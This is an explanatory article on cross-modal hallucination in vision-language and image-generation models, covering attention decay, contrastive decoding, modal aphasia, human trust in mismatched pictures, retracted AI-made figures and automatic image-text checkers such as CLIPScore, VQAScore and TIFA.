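The last row of the table shows a test of whether the models underuse evidence they already have. In two models the researchers examined, attention to the counted parts was 20 to 35 per cent higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. To find out whether attention affects accuracy, they added log α to the attention scores of those parts, with α set to 2 or 3. Since the softmax raises *e* to the power of each score, this doubles or triples the weight of those parts relative to the rest. Accuracy rose by 3.3 points, so the models had some usable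 evidence. That gain is an upper estimate because the researchers picked the best of 12 settings for each model.

None of the changes closed more than about a tenth of the 48-point gap between models and people. Suppose a model weighed its prior against the evidence, as in the example with the dog. If the warning raised its prior for five legs from 0.05 to 0.30, the same 10-to-1 evidence would raise the probability of five from 34 to 81 per cent. The actual gain from the warning was about four points. Either the warning hardly changes the prior, or the models often don't weigh the evidence at all and produce the usual number once they recognise the subject. Alzahrani and colleagues favour the second explanation and compare it with the fast, automatic thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1.

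### Attention to the image in long answers

In most of these tests, the model answers with a single number and writes little or nothing before it. A long description or chain of reasoning adds another difficulty, because each new word competes with the image for the model's attention.

The attention weights at each step add up to 1. *Dual-Latent Memory Routing for Vision-Language Reasoning* (2026) sets out what follows as the text grows. With L_v image tokens, L question tokens and t − 1 tokens of answer already written, evenly spread attention would give the image a share of

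L_v / (L_v + L + t − 1)

If attention were spread evenly over 600 image tokens, a 50-token question and the answer so far, the image would receive 92 per cent of it at the first token of the answer and 37.5 per cent after 950 tokens. Real attention is uneven, so a model could compensate by focusing more on the image tokens as the answer grows, but measurements suggest that it usually doesn't. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) finds that attention to the image is strong only for the first few tens of tokens. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025), attention to the image fell to negligible levels over a long chain of reasoning. It rose sharply when the researchers reinserted the image or added a sentence such as "I have to look back", so the decline is reversible.

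It is less certain that the decline causes hallucinations. According to *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026), the 30 per cent of tokens with the least attention to the image are hallucinated markedly more often than the rest. This is only an association, and the later parts of a description tend to cover smaller and less obvious things, which are easier to get wrong regardless of attention. *Remember-R1* (2026) measures "visual forgetting" as the image's average share of attention early in an answer minus its share late in the answer, but acknowledges that attention doesn't fully characterise a model's behaviour.

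In VLMBias, accuracy rose to about 40 per cent as the reasoning got longer, then fell as it got longer still. Fading attention could explain the fall, but so could models' tendency to reason longest about the questions that are hardest for them.

### Visual contrastive decoding

If a model hallucinates because its expectations about language overpower the image, then subtracting those expectations should reduce hallucination. Leng, Zhang and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2023, called visual contrastive decoding (VCD). The model processes the question twice, once with the real image and once with a copy covered in random noise. The noisy copy is meant to hide the visual evidence and leave only the prior. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, give the formula for the new score of each candidate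 token *y*:

s_VCD(y) = (1 + α) · s(y | image) − α · s(y | noisy image)

Here *s* is the score before the softmax turns scores into probabilities, and α sets the strength of the correction. A second rule discards any token whose original probability is below a fraction β (usually a tenth) of the most probable token's. Without this rule, the subtraction could promote a nonsensical word.

The dog shows what the formula does. A difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds, so we can work with the odds directly. With the real image, the odds are 1.9 to 1 in favour of four legs (0.95 against 0.5). If the noisy copy leaves only the prior, the odds there are 19 to 1. With α = 1, the new odds for four are

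1.9² / 19 = 0.19

and the probability of five rises from 34 to 84 per cent. In effect, the method counts the visual evidence twice, setting 10 × 10 = 100 against a prior of 19.

This depends on how the model responds to the noisy copy. If the noise also hides that the animal is a dog, the second run may give even odds. The result is then 1.9² = 3.6 to 1 for four, which is worse than before. If the fifth leg is still visible through the noise, both runs give the same odds and the result doesn't change.

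Bendre and colleagues found that VCD does not work as intended. They used POPE's questions about whether an object is in a photograph and examined all the cases where LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes". An effective correction would lower the score of "yes" when the object is absent. VCD raised it in 96.5 per cent of the cases where the object was absent, by an average of 3.3 units of log-odds, compared with 3.6 when the object was present. The noisy copy of the image made the model lean towards "no" in both groups, so subtracting its scores pushed both towards "yes".

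Their results on captions were also negative. With plain sampling, which picks each token at random according to its probability, 57.4 per cent of LLaVA's captions mentioned an absent object, compared with 57.2 per cent with VCD and 53.4 per cent with only the rule that removes improbable tokens. Greedy decoding did best, at 50.0 per cent, and also did best on two newer small models. When the researchers replaced the correction from VCD's subtraction with random numbers of similar size, LLaVA's figure was 51.4 per cent. Improvements that earlier work credited to the subtraction may therefore come from the rule that removes improbable tokens.

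Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, found more mixed results for the wider family of methods. They gave models 2,000 photographs, each with a question about which of five objects it contains, and measured whether the correction increased the right object's lead over the wrong ones. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on questions with one right answer.

| Method | What the second run changes | Correction favours the right object | Accuracy, α = 1 | Accuracy, α = 3 |
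|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | – | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| VCD | Adds noise to the image | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | Adds a misleading instruction | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | Keeps only the least useful image tokens | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | Alters image tokens according to attention | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

The two studies agree about VCD. On four models, its correction favoured the right object in 34 to 61 per cent of the single-answer questions, not far from chance. They disagree about the rest of the family. Bendre and colleagues also reject ICD and SID but didn't test AvisC, which did best in Chen and colleagues' tests. The accuracy figures in *CONCOR* come from sampling, so they don't show whether AvisC would beat greedy decoding. But the direction of the correction doesn't depend on how the model picks a token, and for AvisC it was right almost every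 time. Both studies used small, mostly old open models.

VCD's failure is weak evidence against the language-prior account, because the noisy copy doesn't isolate the prior. Bendre and colleagues found that even with a noisy image, the model's internal vectors still carried much of the information about which objects were present. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Summary-Guided Decoding* (2024) adds that when the prior already dominates the normal run, the two runs give similar results, leaving little to subtract. *CRoPS* (2026) makes the same point about the later part of a long answer, where the next word depends mostly on the text so far. It proposes a second run without the image or the most important words.

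*Cross-Image Contrastive Decoding* (2025) gives the account some support. It replaces the noisy copy with an unrelated photograph, because language habits are much the same whatever the image. It reports that a randomly chosen photograph works about as well as a carefully chosen one. This may remove general habits of description, but a photograph of a beach doesn't produce the expectations that come from recognising a dog, so the method can't use it to remove them.

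### When a prompt conflicts with expectation

Image generators can also follow expectation when the prompt contradicts it. While making pictures for VLMBias, Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings in its logo, and it often drew the usual four. The clocks that stay at 10:10 are a similar case.

In diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion, part of the problem is cross-attention, which lets each region of the picture draw on the words of the prompt. Suppose the prompt is "two brown dogs and a black cat", and the region that is turning into the cat scores 2 with "cat", 1.5 with "brown", 1 with "black" and 0 with "dogs". The softmax gives weights of 0.47, 0.29, 0.17 and 0.06. The region receives more information about brown than about black, so the cat may come out brown. The attention formula doesn't tie "black" to "cat", so that link has to come from the text encoder,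 and CLIP's training does little to teach it.

An object can disappear in a similar way. Suppose "dogs" scores slightly higher than "cat" in every region early on, when the picture is still mostly noise. Each region then takes more from "dogs", so the next step starts from a picture that looks a little more like dogs. That can raise the scores for "dogs" again, until no region is left for the cat. *Attend-and-Excite* gave evidence for this account, because strengthening a neglected word brought back many missing objects.

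Most diffusion models also use classifier-free guidance to make the picture follow the prompt more closely. During training, the program leaves out the caption for some of the images, so the network learns to predict noise both with and without a prompt. When generating a picture, it makes both predictions at each step and exaggerates the difference:

ε̂ = ε(z_t, ∅) + w · [ε(z_t, y) − ε(z_t, ∅)]

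Here z_t is the noisy latent, y is the prompt, ∅ is an empty prompt and w is the guidance scale. If one entry of the prediction is 0.20 without the prompt and 0.24 with it, a scale of 7.5 gives 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.04 = 0.50. If w = 1 + α, the formula has the same form as VCD, with the empty prompt in place of the noisy image.

In an idealised case, guidance raises the evidence from the prompt to the power w. Suppose the model's prior is 0.95 for an Audi with four rings and 0.05 for one with five, and the prompt favours five by 10 to 1. The model would draw five rings 34 per cent of the time without guidance (w = 1) and 84 per cent of the time with w = 2. Stable Diffusion commonly uses a w of about 7, which ought to overwhelm the prior.

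Stronger guidance often doesn't correct the image, because it can amplify only the differences that the prompt makes to the network's predictions. If "five rings" has almost no effect on the prediction, the evidence is close to 1 to 1, and 1 to the power of 7 is still 1. The older models that Güzelant and colleagues tested drew clock hands almost regardless of the requested time, so stronger guidance would have had little to amplify. If the network wrongly connects brown with the cat, guidance strengthens that mistake too. Users also can't keep raising the scale, because very high values tend to produce garish pictures with little variety.

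### Modal aphasia

A unified multimodal model can be worse at describing an image from memory than at drawing it. Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Modal Aphasia*, using posters for nine well-known films. They asked ChatGPT-5 to draw each poster from memory and, separately, to describe it in words. Claude Opus 4.1 compiled a list of requirements for each poster and graded both versions, and the researchers checked its work. The descriptions failed about 45 per cent of the requirements and the drawings about 6 per cent. The researchers call this gap modal aphasia, after the loss of language that can follow brain damage.

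One requirement for a Harry Potter poster was that Harry hold the Sword of Gryffindor. ChatGPT-5 drew the poster almost perfectly but described him as holding a wand. Anyone who knew the films but had forgotten the poster would naturally guess a wand, so the description seems to be based on expectation here too.

The 45 per cent is probably too high. After a first review of the outputs, the researchers added every invented character or feature they had found to the list of things that must not appear. Only the descriptions contained such inventions, so they were almost bound to fail these entries, and failed about 95 per cent of them. This problem doesn't affect smaller mistakes, such as the wand, which were still about five times as common in the descriptions. The study also covers only one commercial product. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Grok couldn't reproduce the posters, so there was no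 gap to measure.

OpenAI has not published how ChatGPT-5 generates images, so Aerni and colleagues repeated the test on two open unified models, Janus-Pro and Harmon. They made 600 portraits of imaginary people, covering every combination of a set of eye colours, hair colours, hairstyles and accessories, and gave each person a name. They trained the models to generate the right face from the name alone. They updated only the language-model part during this training, so anything the models learned about the faces had to be stored there.

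The models drew the four features accurately. When asked about the same features in multiple-choice questions that gave only the person's name, their accuracy was about a third as high, barely above the 20 per cent expected from guessing. The part of the model that writes text contained the knowledge, but the model still couldn't express it in words.

Memorising pictures doesn't explain the gap either. In a further experiment, the models learned made-up words for shapes, colours, positions and background patterns. They could correctly draw pictures from new combinations of these words, which takes more than remembering particular pictures. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right place in about 97 per cent of its pictures, but when asked what the position words meant, it scored below the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

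Aerni and colleagues regard modal aphasia as a basic property of current unified models. Their experiments show more directly that learning to draw something doesn't automatically teach a model to describe it. They trained models on names paired with pictures, never with descriptions, and they point to a similar imbalance on the web, where a film's title often appears with its poster but seldom with a written description of the poster. Language models have a comparable weakness in text alone, where learning that A is B often fails to teach them that B is A. Including more descriptions in the training data might narrow the gap. Aerni and colleagues suggest letting a model draw a picture as part of its reasoning before it answers. They also warn that safety measures applied only to text may not carry over to images.

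### The same content as text or as an image

How much weight a model gives to information can also depend on whether it arrives as text or as an image. *Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) uses the benchmark REST, which presents each question as ordinary text, as an image of that text, and as a mixture of the two. The models first had to transcribe the image, and the main results count only the questions they transcribed perfectly, so misread letters can't explain a difference in answers between the forms.

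The share of questions that a model answered the same way in all three forms ranged from 6.6 to 90.7 per cent across the 15 models. GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 were the most consistent, but GPT-5-mini still failed in at least one form on 8.7 per cent of the questions that it could solve in another. Most models did best with ordinary text. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, GPT-4o-mini got 84.4 per cent of questions right when they were given as text and 77.0 per cent when they were given as images.

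The low end of the range is less informative. A model that guesses among four options will give the same answer three times in only 1 case out of 16, or 6.25 per cent, so the weakest model's score may reflect guessing. Two wordings of the same question in plain text would probably also produce some disagreement, so REST measures more than the difference between media.

Models could also do better with text because they are already familiar with the questions, since MMLU and similar tests are widely available online in written form. Van Sprang and colleagues checked this with newly written systems of equations. GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 were consistent on about 92 per cent of these, and GPT-4o-mini on only 39 per cent. The Gemma and GPT models again did best with text, but several others did as well or better with images, so the preference for text is common but not universal.

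Moving a question into the image can also change what a model reports seeing. In *What Color Is the Text?*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed 16 models the name of one colour printed in another, such as "red" in blue ink. GPT-4o gave the written word instead of the ink colour 12.5 per cent of the time when the question was in the prompt, and 47 per cent of the time when the same question was printed inside the image. All 16 models made this mistake more often with the printed question, though for Gemini 3 Flash the rise was only from 8 to 14 per cent.

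The test uses 59 colour names, many of them obscure, so the models seldom named the exact ink colour under either condition. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked separately at colours that a model had named correctly when the question was in the prompt. With the question in the image, the models gave the written word for about 52 per cent of these, but the samples were small and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 67 per cent. The printed question may also be ambiguous, because "the text" could refer to the question itself, which is printed in black.

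## Why do people accept mismatched images and text?

People can find a wrong caption or picture credible because the picture looks well made, the text is worded confidently, or the two seem to support each other. Psychologists have studied the third reason most closely, mainly with ordinary photographs and short written claims. Most of that work doesn't involve AI, so it is only indirect evidence about hallucinated captions and pictures.

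### Photographs that prove nothing

People are slightly more likely to believe that macadamia nuts belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches when a photograph of macadamias appears next to the claim. The photograph is nonprobative, meaning that it relates to the claim but gives no evidence for or against it. In *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*, Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012) named this effect "truthiness", the comedian Stephen Colbert's word for truth that comes from the gut.

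In the first experiment, 92 students in New Zealand saw the names of 80 celebrities, half with a photograph of the person at work, and had three seconds to judge each one. Some students judged the claim "This famous person is alive" and the others "This famous person is dead". The photographs made students in both groups more likely to answer "true", mostly for names they didn't know well. If the photographs had simply made people look alive, students would have been less likely to answer "true" to the claims about death.

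A repeat with 48 Canadian students gave the same result. In another experiment, a short written description of the person in the photograph (sex, hair, occupation and so on) worked about as well as the photograph, so the effect doesn't depend on a special trust in photographs. The last experiment used trivia, such as the claim about macadamias, and the effect was clearest for difficult questions.

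### How large is the effect?

*The Photo-Truthiness Effect* (King-Nyberg, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Victoria, reports six more experiments with trivia, all preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their plans in advance. The table compares them with the original four, using only the groups that saw each claim and photograph together. Cohen's d is the average difference between a person's answers with and without photographs, divided by the standard deviation of that difference. For the 2012 results, it is the square root of F/N, where F is the published test statistic and N is the number of people.

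| Experiment | People | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, celebrities, New Zealand | 92 | 0.23 |
| 2012, celebrities, Canada | 48 | 0.47 |
| 2012, celebrities, photograph or description | 54 | 0.44 |
| 2012, trivia | 70 | 0.31 |
| King-Nyberg, experiments 1–3 | 503 | 0.20 |
| King-Nyberg, experiment 4 | 103 | 0.24 |
| King-Nyberg, experiment 5 | 138 | 0.11 (not significant) |
| King-Nyberg, experiment 6 | 143 | 0.22 |

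Weighted by number of participants, the average effect is 0.34 in the 2012 experiments and 0.19 in the later ones. The 2012 average may be higher because small first studies often overestimate an effect, but the celebrity task may also have been more sensitive. King-Nyberg puts the typical published effect at about 0.20, noting that publication bias may have inflated it and that there is no formal meta-analysis.

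The photographs had a small effect. In the sixth experiment, people called 58 per cent of the claims true with a photograph and 54 per cent without one. Repetition had a much larger effect. In the fourth experiment, people who had already read the claims once, before a set of puzzles, called 73 per cent of them true, compared with 56 per cent for people reading them for the first time. People also consistently believed some claims less with a photograph.

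Not every replication has found the truthiness effect. *A Picture Corrects a Thousand Words* (Pulm, Gast and Rummel, 2024) found none, either immediately or after 48 hours. *A picture is worth a thousand words*, a conference abstract by Pulm and Rummel on what appears to be the same experiment, gives a sample of 96 people. With that sample and a true d of 0.2, a study has only about a 50 per cent chance of a significant result, so the failure is weak evidence against the effect. An earlier study, *The effect of nonprobative photographs on truthiness persists over time* (2013), found the effect after two days.

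### When the effect disappears

A more serious limit is that the effect of photographs depends on people comparing claims. *Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts*, by Newman, Garry and colleagues, reports eight experiments that varied which photographs each person saw. Related photographs raised belief in claims when the other claims had no photograph. Unrelated photographs, such as a lizard beside a claim about thermometers, lowered belief when the other claims had none. Photographs made no difference when each person saw only claims with related photographs, only claims with unrelated ones, or only claims without any.

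That last result comes from two experiments with 301 people each. Comparing different people is a less sensitive method, but an effect of the usual size would probably still have shown up. The confidence interval for related photographs ran from −0.11 to 0.07, while the effects in the mixed experiments were 0.16 and 0.17 on the same scale. A social media feed, where some posts have pictures and others don't, resembles the mixed experiments, while a slide deck with an illustration on every page is closer to the two that showed no effect.

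The effect of photographs on belief also depends on the kind of claim. Newman, Azad and colleagues (2016) asked people about future prices and found that photographs raised belief in positive claims but had very little effect on negative ones. Whitehead, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Pictures Are Not Always Worth a Thousand Words*, found that adding nonprobative pictures didn't make corrections of misinformation more effective.

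### Easier to imagine, or apparent evidence?

Psychologists have two main explanations. A photograph may make a claim easier to imagine, and people may mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Or they may treat the photograph as weak evidence because they assume nobody would include it without a reason.

Zhang, Newman and Schwarz (2021), in *When photos backfire*, tested whether photographs make claims more believable by making them easier to process or by serving as evidence. They used claims such as "Shrimp will have increased more in price than Roses". People think first about the subject of such a sentence, here the shrimp, and then compare it with the other item. A picture of shrimp should therefore make the claim easier to process, while a picture of roses should make it harder. If people treated the photographs as evidence, either picture should make the claim more believable.

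The 603 participants in the first experiment accepted 57.7 per cent of claims with a photograph of the subject and 53.1 per cent of those without one. Across both experiments, photographs of the other item lowered acceptance, but only when the subject was already easy to picture. Both results fit the explanation based on ease.

But the experiments tested the second explanation, that people treat pictures as evidence, where it was weakest, because no photograph of shrimp could be evidence about the price of shrimp in three months' time. A generated picture can show the event that a text describes, and then it does look like evidence. The experiments also never used a photograph that contradicted its claim. A picture with the blue cup on the wrong side of the red book still shows a cup and a book, so it might make the false sentence easier to imagine, at least until the reader checks which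 side the cup is on.

### Realistic pictures and false headlines

*People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images* (Guo, Zhong and Hu, 2025) studied a case closer to generative AI. The researchers wrote a false headline to match each of 20 pictures made with the image generator Midjourney, and added 20 true headlines with real photographs. The 212 participants rated each picture's realism, then saw the headline and rated how much evidence the picture gave for it. Later they rated their belief in the headline from 0 to 10.

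Each extra point of realism was associated with 0.36 points more belief in a false headline, and each extra point of evidence with 0.29. Participants rated realism before they saw the headline, so belief in the headline can't have influenced that rating. The event itself is a likelier confound, because a far-fetched event may make its picture look unreal and would make the headline hard to believe with any picture. To rule this out, the researchers would need to pair each headline with a more realistic and a less realistic picture of the same event.

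On average, participants rated their belief in the false headlines at 4.1 out of 10 and in the true ones at 4.8. A separate group, who didn't rate the pictures first, gave the false headlines 4.4, so examining a picture closely may make people a little more sceptical. Telling participants which headlines were false lowered belief in them to 2.1, and this worked about equally well however realistic the picture was.

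Other studies suggest that a realistic or polished picture may not make the accompanying text more credible. In *Visualizing pathogens*, a study of illustrations of germs, a realistic style made the images more credible but had no significant effect on the credibility of the information beside them. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* describes a well-known study in which readers rated the reasoning in a neuroscience article more highly when it included a brain image, and a large replication that found little or no effect.

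### Confident captions

A caption doesn't show the model's confidence in each word. Sighted readers can check the caption against the picture, but blind readers often have no other source for what the picture shows.

*CANVAS* (2026), which tested AI descriptions of artworks, found that no model signalled uncertainty in more than 10 per cent of its descriptions. It cites an earlier finding by MacLeod and colleagues that blind and low-vision users trust captions too much when they are phrased with certainty. Some of the descriptions also relied on the model recognising a famous work, an approach that would produce confident errors for works that are obscure or misidentified.

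*CANVAS* recommends telling the model to separate observation from interpretation and to hedge when it identifies people, places or events. Titles and dates should come from the museum's catalogue, and a sighted reviewer should check each description before publication. The hedges would help listeners only if the model used them more often on wrong statements than on right ones.

### Do experts notice errors in AI-made figures?

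Experts find many errors when asked to look for them. The review *Artificial intelligence in biomedical visualization and education* describes a study of 110 pictures of normal and malformed hearts made by DALL-E 3, an older OpenAI model. The study's reviewers judged 80.8 per cent of the pictures anatomically wrong or fabricated, and found incorrect text in 85.2 per cent. In *Assessment of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models in Creating Medical Illustrations*, pictures of corneal transplants had excellent clarity and detail but showed invented structures and the wrong surgical steps. ChatGPT-4o rated AI-made illustrations of these operations more favourably than human reviewers did.

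Klug and Pietsch (2024), in *Can artificial intelligence help for scientific illustration?*, comment that such pictures please at first glance, but single details may give them away. This is plausible, but grading studies can't show how many readers look closely enough to notice those details, because the graders knew that their task was to find mistakes. A doctor leafing through a journal is usually reading for something else. A direct test would give readers an article containing a figure with a planted error, ask them about the article in general, and count how many mention the error. No one appears to have published such a test for AI-made scientific figures.

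In the counting experiments in the last section, people's majority answer was nearly always right, but the question directed them to the legs or ears. Even a careful reader may need the original data to spot an error in a chart, such as the extra circle among the most visited websites. For this reason, *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI tools for scientists, leaves researchers to verify that the figures they commission match their method or data.

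Recognizing that an image is synthetic doesn't tell people whether it matches its text, since a generated diagram may be entirely correct and a genuine photograph may have a false caption. Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues (2026), in *Registered report*, found that people judged images more credible if they had seen them before, whether the images were genuine or AI-generated. Suspicion can hurt people who use AI images honestly. In *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action*, realistic pictures of disasters stirred stronger emotions but also made people feel manipulated, especially when they suspected or knew that the pictures were artificial.

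### The rat figure and later cases

In February 2024, *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology* published a review article on sperm stem cells, with figures that its authors said they had made with Midjourney. One figure showed a rat with impossibly large genitals and had labels such as "testtomcels". Readers mocked it on social media, and the journal retracted the article three days after publication. In the retraction notice, the journal cited concerns about the AI-generated figures and said the article didn't meet its standards of editorial and scientific rigour.

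Frontiers said that one of the reviewers had raised valid concerns about the figures and asked for changes before the article was published, but that the authors had not responded and its own process had failed to act on this. Since at least one expert noticed problems, the case does not prove that experts overlook even absurd errors.

In November 2025, *Scientific Reports*, a Springer Nature journal, published a paper on diagnosing autism with machine learning that included an infographic with labels such as "runctitional features". The journal retracted the paper the following month.

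In the opinion article *AI images are more convincing than ever*, Li (2026) warns that convincing AI images are now getting into journals and undermining trust in science. The two retractions are poor evidence about convincing images, because their errors were easy to see. Anyone can spot and share a nonsense word, but only a specialist would recognise a reversed arrow in a clean diagram, and even then might attribute it to the authors rather than to AI. Publicly known cases will therefore tend to involve garbled figures, even if subtler errors are more common in print.

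### Fifty inches and 144 centimetres

An image that Henk van Ess, who teaches verification to journalists, posted on X shows how a legible detail can be wrong. It appears to be a photograph of a courier's office, with a large box containing a 50-inch television. He challenged people to work out why the picture isn't real without using a detector. According to Creative Bloq, a design magazine, one answer is that the box equates 50 inches with 144 centimetres. The correct conversion is

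50 × 2.54 = 127 cm

and 144 centimetres would be about 56.7 inches.

Both numbers are legible and are plausible sizes for a television, so a viewer has to do the conversion, or know roughly what the answer should be, to notice that one is wrong. The picture also has visual faults, including what looks like a third leg on one person, odd shadows, and floor tiles with inconsistent perspective. A better image model or a few minutes of editing could remove these faults without correcting the measurement.

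By the definitions used earlier, this is an error of factuality. Whether the picture is also unfaithful depends on its prompt, which might have contained the wrong figure. The wrong measurement doesn't prove that the picture is synthetic, because a manufacturer could print the same mistake on a real box.

### Could preference training reward polish?

Developers often train models on human preferences. People see two outputs and choose the better one, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. A common formula for the probability that people prefer picture A to picture B is

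P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the reward model's score. The developer then trains the image model to produce pictures with high scores.

This could favour polished errors even if every rater cares about accuracy. Suppose picture A is more attractive but has a mistake, and B is plain and correct. Raters who notice the mistake choose A only 10 per cent of the time, and raters who miss it choose A 80 per cent of the time. If 30 per cent of raters notice, A wins

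0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.59

or 59 per cent of the comparisons. The reward model then learns to score A higher than B by ln(0.59/0.41), or about 0.36, and training moves the image model towards pictures like A. With these numbers, more than 43 per cent of raters would have to notice the mistake before the correct picture won.

This remains a hypothesis for cross-modal errors, although several earlier results are consistent with it. Training a captioning model to maximise its CIDEr score made it mention absent objects more often, but CIDEr is an automatic score, not a measure of human preference. On GenOlympiad, the pictures that GPT-6 Astra drew by program were correct more often than GPT-Image-2.5's but received lower ratings for attractiveness. Correctness and attractiveness therefore don't always go together, but the rater was a language model, and no one used its ratings for training.

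Rapidata's full wine glasses are evidence to the contrary, since the model improved when raters followed a list of criteria. Preference training can therefore reward correctness when raters know what to check. A proper test would be to train two copies of the same image model on the same pairs of pictures, one with quick overall preferences and the other with choices from raters who had checked every detail of the prompt, and then count the errors in new pictures from each copy.

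## How can a detector check an image against its text?

People miss many mismatches between images and text, and checking every detail by hand is slow, so researchers have built programs to do the checking. The simplest programs give a single score for how well the image and text match. Others split the text into questions or claims and check each one separately, and a few mark the exact words that are wrong.

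If the prompt is "a blue cup to the left of a red book" and the image model draws a red cup to the left of a blue book, three of the prompt's five claims are true, because both objects are present and the cup is on the correct side. The two claims about colour are false.

### One score for the whole pair

CLIPScore measures the similarity between CLIP's vectors for an image and a text. *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) gives the formula as

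CLIPScore(c, v) = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

where c is the text's vector and v is the image's, so scores run from 0 to 2.5. Unlike CIDEr, CLIPScore doesn't need captions written by people, and *CLIPScore* (2021) reports that it still agreed with human ratings more closely than CIDEr did. It was weaker on news captions, which require knowledge of the context.

In the invented example used to explain CLIP, the text had the vector (4, 3) and the correct picture had (3, 4). Their similarity is 0.96, which gives a CLIPScore of 2.40. If the picture with the swapped colours has the vector (12, 5), its similarity to the text is 0.969 and its CLIPScore is 2.42, higher than the correct picture's. Real vectors could easily produce the same error, because CLIP learned little in training about which colour belongs to which object.

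*Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) tested CLIPScore on Winoground, where each pair of captions uses the same words in a different order. The table gives the percentage of test cases that each method got right. PickScore is a version of CLIP with extra training on human preferences.

| | Right caption for both pictures | Right picture for both captions | Both |
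|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| CLIPScore | 27.8 | 11.5 | 7.8 |
| PickScore | 23.8 | 12.5 | 6.8 |
| People | 89.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |

CLIPScore did much worse than guessing at choosing the right picture for each caption. A scorer that ignores word order would too, because it would give two captions with the same words the same score for any given picture. It would therefore choose the same picture for both captions and always get one of them wrong.

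Lin and colleagues proposed VQAScore instead. It puts the text into a fixed question, "Does this figure show '{text}'? Please answer yes or no", and gives the question and the image to a VLM. The score is the probability that the model assigns to "yes":

VQAScore(i, t) = P("Yes" | i, q(t))

where i is the image, t the text and q(t) the question. Suppose a VLM gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 for the correct picture of the cup and book, and 0.70 for the one with the swapped colours. If we looked only at its answers, both pictures would pass, and VLMs do tend to say "yes" too readily, as the POPE results showed. The probabilities still rank the pictures correctly, and for this reason Lin and colleagues consider it essential to use them.

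Lin and colleagues also replaced LLaVA's language model with FlanT5. In LLaVA, the image tokens come before the question, so the question can't affect how the language model processes them. FlanT5 processes the image and question together, so each can influence the other. On Winoground and a similar test, VQAScore did two to five times as well as scorers that perform at chance level.

The score can be used to choose among generated pictures. *GenAI-Bench* (2024), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, had models generate nine pictures for each prompt and kept the one with the highest VQAScore. This significantly raised people's ratings of how well the pictures matched the prompts. The method also works with closed models such as DALL-E 3, since it needs only the finished pictures.

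Choosing the best of nine pictures is easier than deciding whether one is wrong. A user who sees only the score of 0.70 has to pick a cut-off and can't tell from the score that the colours are the problem.

### Questions about each part

TIFA, which Hu, Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, does show where a picture fails. According to Lim, Choi and Shim (2025), in *Evaluating Image Hallucination in Text-to-Image Generation with Question-Answering*, it sorts the elements of a prompt into 12 categories and has a language model, GPT-3, write questions with expected answers. A second model that can process images answers the questions from the picture, and the score is the share of answers that match:

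TIFA score = matching answers / all questions

The table applies this method to the picture with the swapped colours and to one that shows only a red book.

| Question | Expected | Colours swapped | Cup missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a cup? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is there a book? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the cup blue? | Yes | No | ? |
| Is the book red? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is the cup to the left of the book? | Yes | Yes | ? |

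The swapped picture scores 3/5, and the failed questions show that the colours are wrong. The picture without a cup is harder to score, because two of the questions, whether the cup is blue and whether it is on the left, no longer make sense. A VLM will usually answer them anyway. If it answers "yes" to both, the picture scores 4/5, higher than the swapped picture, which contains both objects.

Davidsonian Scene Graph, which Cho, Hu and colleagues published in 2024, offers a way around this problem. It breaks the prompt into small propositions and records in a graph which ones depend on others. "The cup is blue" depends on "there is a cup", so a checker that finds no cup can skip the question about its colour. The picture without a cup scores 2/5 if the checker counts skipped questions as failures and 2/3 if it leaves them out. Counting them as failures makes more sense for a prompt, because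 the user asked for a blue cup on the left and didn't get one.

Both methods depend on good questions. For the prompt "someone talks on the phone happily while another person sits angrily", Lin and colleagues found that Davidsonian Scene Graph generated the questions "is the someone happy?" and "is there another person?". An image with the two moods reversed could get a "yes" to both. They conclude that a single question about the whole prompt works better for complicated sentences. Kamath and colleagues found that separate questions worked slightly better on GenEval 2, but its prompts are easy to split into parts.

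### Facts that the prompt leaves out

A question taken from the prompt can't reveal a mistake about something the prompt doesn't mention. If someone asks for "a molecule of methane" and gets a picture with three hydrogen atoms, the answer to "Is there a molecule in the image?" is still yes. To detect the error, a checker needs a fact that isn't in the prompt, which is that methane has four hydrogen atoms.

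Lim and colleagues designed a test called I-HallA for such errors of factuality. They built it in three stages:

1. Ten graduate students collected 200 prompts from science and history textbooks, mostly captions, together with the matching figures. Five image models then drew pictures for the same prompts.
2. GPT-4o explained why each textbook figure was correct and what was wrong with a picture that DALL-E 3 had drawn for the same prompt. The students corrected the explanations.
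3. GPT-4o used the explanations to write five multiple-choice questions for each prompt, and the students reviewed them. One of the five options is always "None of the above".

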